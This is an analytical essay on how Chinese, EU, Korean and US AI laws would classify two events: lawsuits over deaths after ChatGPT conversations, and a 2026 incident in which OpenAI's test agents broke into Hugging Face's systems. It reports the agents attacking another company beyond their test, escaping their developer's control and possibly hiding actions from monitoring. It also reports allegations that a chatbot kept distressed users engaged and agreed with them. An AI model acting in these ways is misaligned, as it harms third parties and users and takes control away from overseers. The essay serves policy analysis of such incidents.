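China added AI to a national law by amending its Cybersecurity Law, with the changes in force since 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, published by People's Daily Online, quotes a member of China's top political advisory body who sees this as leaving room for trial and error while controlling risks.

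The article is addressed to the state and doesn't define any category of dangerous model, so a company can't use it to tell whether its product is covered. It matters mainly because it gives later AI rules a basis in national law. The law's opening article lists what the law protects: cybersecurity, China's sovereignty in cyberspace, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations.

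China's National Emergency Response Plan, which the government revised in early 2025, also mentions AI safety among the risks to prepare for, along with epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan organises the work of public authorities. If a faulty AI system caused an explosion that killed 35 factory workers, officials would treat it as an extremely serious accident, whatever risk grade the system had before.

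### The citizen and the state in one article

According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 1 of the rules on human-like AI gives their purposes as healthy development, national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. A rule meant to stop a lonely teenager from harming himself therefore also has national security as a purpose. The first principle of Framework 3.0 goes further and calls for prompt action against risks to human survival, as well as to people's rights, the public interest and national security.

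A National Data Administration draft from November 2026 also puts different kinds of harm in one provision, according to etnet's report (2026). It would prohibit AI companies from generating content that endangers national security, infringes privacy or copyright, or contradicts "mainstream values". A company that took reasonable measures could use them to reduce or avoid liability.

Chinese officials see no conflict between protecting people and protecting the state. Under Xi Jinping's "comprehensive national security" concept, the people's security is the purpose of national security and political security is its foundation. On this view, a state that loses control of public opinion can't protect anyone's health. The connection is easier to make in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes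 the foreign ministry's spokesman as saying that China puts equal emphasis on AI development and security.

Priorities can differ within the government. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks in September 2026. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he put political security first, because hostile forces could use AI to produce rumours cheaply and in large quantities. Cyberattacks came second, followed by leaks of secrets, foreign technological dominance, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. None of the six is about injury to an individual user.

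In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that Framework 2.0 reflects both the Communist Party's "unwavering" focus on information content and growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The OhmyNews commentary similarly notes that version 3.0 lists threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare" as well as the catastrophic risks that American lawmakers discuss.

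Critics can object that the scheme treats political speech and physical danger as one kind of risk. In September 2025 the Ministry of Public Security announced the detention of a man who had allegedly used AI to invent a story that two officials had been punished. The authorities said he had severely disrupted public order, though the report mentions no physical harm. Companies also have limited staff, so if most of their test questions concern politics and discrimination, they will probably spend less time testing whether the model gives dangerous advice about medicines.

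The EU's Digital Services Act also mixes different kinds of risk, putting elections, public security and mental health in one list. China's standard keeps its groups of risks separate, and the country's rules for companion chatbots are more specific about users in crisis than the EU's AI Act is. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

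The reply is convincing when the interests align, as when someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, but much weaker when they conflict. Suppose a resident uses a chatbot to write a warning that the local waterworks is contaminated, and thousands of people share it. If she is right, the warning protects their health. Local officials may still call it a rumour that disturbs public order, and the chatbot's provider can't tell from an article that protects both interests which one comes first.

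## Two events sorted under each law

Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025 over the deaths of people who had talked to ChatGPT at length. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The deaths are clear cases of individual safety harm. Nobody has reported any injuries from the intrusion, but lawmakers usually classify that kind of danger under systemic risk or national security.

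### The lawsuits over deaths

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, brought the best-known case. Their main allegation is that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become, but ChatGPT continued them because the company put engagement before safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

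In February 2026 a California judge put twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) calls the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, but doesn't decide whether any allegation is true. By December Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 suits in the group, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

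One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that his father believes ChatGPT convinced the boy he was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental-health problems. If that is right, OpenAI can't use the explanation it gives in the Raine case. Tech Justice Law also represents two people who are recovering from psychosis that they say ChatGPT caused, so not every suit is about a death.

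A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the case continue alongside a state case over the mother's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes him as reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. This too is a procedural ruling, not a finding of fault.

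The state court has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, so they must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it provides a service. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes another case where a court treated a mass-marketed chatbot app as a product at an early stage, and also let claims proceed against a company that had supplied the underlying technology. The decision about the supplier could matter for small companion apps built on another company's model.

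### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Together, these figures imply roughly 1.05 million people a week in the first group and 490,000 in the second.

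The company made these estimates using its own detection methods. Any group of 700 million users would include many people who think about suicide, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. The estimates show that the group at risk is very large, but not what caused these people's condition or how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

### California's companion-chatbot law

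California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) directly targets this danger. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for customer service and similar business purposes, some video game characters, and simple voice assistants.

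The test is what the chatbot can do, whereas the EU's high-risk category depends on what the provider intends it for. SB 243 therefore probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI could argue that a general assistant isn't a companion. The law has no threshold for users, revenue or training compute. An operator has to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human
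- have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers their protocols and the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, but not deaths. The referral count is a weak measure because, by OpenAI's account, the Raine case would have added more than 100 referrals, and the report wouldn't have shown that the boy had died. Unlike China's draft rules for companion services, SB 243 doesn't require a human to take over the conversation.

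Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Adam Raine died before the law existed. Mathias Habib died after it took effect, but the law applies to operators that serve users in California, so his family in Lebanon probably can't rely on it. His father is suing under ordinary liability law instead.

### The same deaths under other laws

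SB 53, California's law on frontier models, almost certainly doesn't treat these deaths as a catastrophe. They happened in separate incidents, and the conduct Tech Justice Law alleges, which includes manslaughter and encouraging suicide, isn't on the law's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. A loss of control that kills even one person would be a reportable incident, but the families say that ChatGPT held users' attention as OpenAI had designed it to. The result would be the same under New York's amended law.

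A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must report even a single death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. But the coordinated lawsuits focus on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the AI Act gives models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the company itself must judge whether its model probably contributed, and it has an obvious reason to be reluctant to say so if it is telling a jury that it didn't cause the death.

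### When many deaths become a systemic risk

The number of deaths alone can't settle this. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average, 700 million users would include 63,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A change to the model that raised the rate by 1% would cause 630 more deaths a year. No family could tell whether their relative's death was one of the 630, and national statistics would hardly move. A 1% decrease would be just as hard to detect.

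A better criterion is whether the deaths have a common cause that the developer could fix. Financial regulators would recognise this as common exposure. The plaintiffs make a similar argument in their petition to coordinate the cases. They say the cases involve the same product, and even the same version, and they blame features such as its memory for intimate details and its tendency to agree with the user. If those features did contribute to the deaths, each new user faces the same danger, and the harm is systemic in the general sense even though the deaths occur separately.

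The evidence doesn't yet establish a common cause. Lawyers selected these cases, so the cases can't show how often the same features did no harm or helped somebody. Researchers would need OpenAI's data to compare users before and after a change in the model, or users of different models. Under the EU's narrower definition, a regulator would also have to show that the most capable models make the harm worse.

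The Digital Services Act avoids much of this difficulty. It requires OpenAI to assess harm to mental well-being in the parts of ChatGPT that the designation covers, even if no one has proved a pattern of deaths.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July 2026. They ran on two models. One was unreleased, and Stan reports that the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) confirms that the intrusion happened during OpenAI's internal testing and that the company called it "unprecedented". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, according to its August technical report, and made its models' involvement public the next day.

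Neither company appears to have published a figure for the damage. A hypothetical $20 million in repairs and lost business, probably an overestimate, would be 2% of the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The other threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and there were none here.

The agents' behaviour matches California's list much better than the chatbot deaths do. The agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and escaped their developer's control. The damage to the company they attacked was limited, but the definition covers foreseeable risks. OpenAI might well have to consider what the same models could do to a hospital or a payment network in its next summary to California of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

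### Which incident duties it may trigger

Under SB 53, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident fit poorly. Nobody has reported a theft of OpenAI's model parameters, the loss of control caused no injury, and the damage is hard to describe as the result of a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, requires no injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

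OpenAI's test was meant to make models pursue advanced exploitation, that is, to find and use security flaws. It presumably wasn't meant to make them escape OpenAI's own controls, so the exclusion may not apply. But a model can escape without deceiving anyone. If the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitoring, the duty to report is much easier to establish, and the 15 days would have ended on 4 August.

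Hugging Face, like OpenAI, could have told the state about the incident. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) shows that members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The EU's rules fit better. Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks, which include cyber offence and loss of control. Signatories must also file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which here would have been by 25 July. OpenAI could object that the Act doesn't apply to models still in research. That defence may work for the unreleased model, but it is weak for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market. The Code also doesn't make clear whether a "cybersecurity breach" includes a break-in at another company, although its mention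 of cyberattacks suggests that it does.

### Why the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover it

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the intrusion when they announced the bill on 23 July. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), so the drafters can't have written it with this case in mind.

In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of a loss of control repeats the exclusion. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) The intrusion began in such a test. The bill also applies to companies that offer the technology to others, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that one of the models was unreleased.

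One could reasonably argue, though, that what the agents did inside another company's systems happened outside the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and that environment was no longer controlled. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the evaluation was still running. Congress could settle the point by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Developers could still provoke dangerous behaviour in private without having to report every instance.

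The chatbot deaths raise a different problem under the same bill, which covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths. Chatbots allegedly caused eight deaths: the four in the wrongful-death suits of November 2025 and those of Adam Raine, Soelberg, his mother and Mathias Habib. A lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, would bring the total to ten, though a gunman's killings are much harder to attribute to a chatbot. Even with ten deaths, the bill might not apply. The families say that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT emotionally intimate. If they prove this, OpenAI could argue that the bill doesn't cover its conduct because the conduct was intended, even though the deaths were not.

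### The events against the laws

The answers in this table are readings of the legal texts, not decisions by regulators. "Clear" means that the law covers this kind of event, even if the facts of a particular case are disputed.

| Law | Deaths after chatbot conversations | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Arguable: mental well-being is a listed risk, but the designation may cover only search | No: the test wasn't part of a designated service |
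| EU high-risk systems | No: a general chatbot isn't a listed use | No: the agents had no listed use |
| EU models with systemic risk, under the Code | Clear for newer models: report within 10 days | Arguable: report within 5 days |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Arguable: only if the model meets the test for very large AI | Arguable: same test |
| California SB 243 | Clear for companion apps, arguable for ChatGPT: yearly count of referrals from 2027 | No |
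| California SB 53 | No: separate incidents and no listed conduct | Arguable: report within 15 days if the agents deceived OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No: same definitions as California | Arguable: report within 72 hours |
| US order of June 2026 | No: it concerns cyber capabilities | No: voluntary review before release, with no incident duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Arguable: ten deaths, if they count together | Arguable: report within 15 days, unless the testing exclusion applies |
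| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No: the conduct isn't on its list | Arguable: it requires reports of a loss of control without injury |
| China, if the services operated there | Clear for companion services, arguable for general assistants | Arguable: the non-binding framework describes such break-ins |

South Korea's high-impact category covers neither event. Developers of very large AI must send the results of their safety work to the minister, so both dangers could appear in those results without a separate report on each incident. Presumably, neither event would count as a catastrophe under Illinois's SB 315 either.

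### What the authorities have said

No AI regulator appears to have published a classification of either event. The European Commission has come closest to classifying the intrusion, but it has confirmed only that it requested information.

American state prosecutors have acted on the deaths before any AI regulator. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They didn't wait for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also accuse it of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. Public nuisance is probably the closest ordinary American law comes to a claim of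 systemic harm, and it requires neither a compute threshold nor a minimum number of deaths.

These are still allegations. OpenAI says it has introduced protections for different age groups and will keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states are citing both the families' wrongful-death cases and AI cybersecurity incidents in court as evidence of how the company manages risk.
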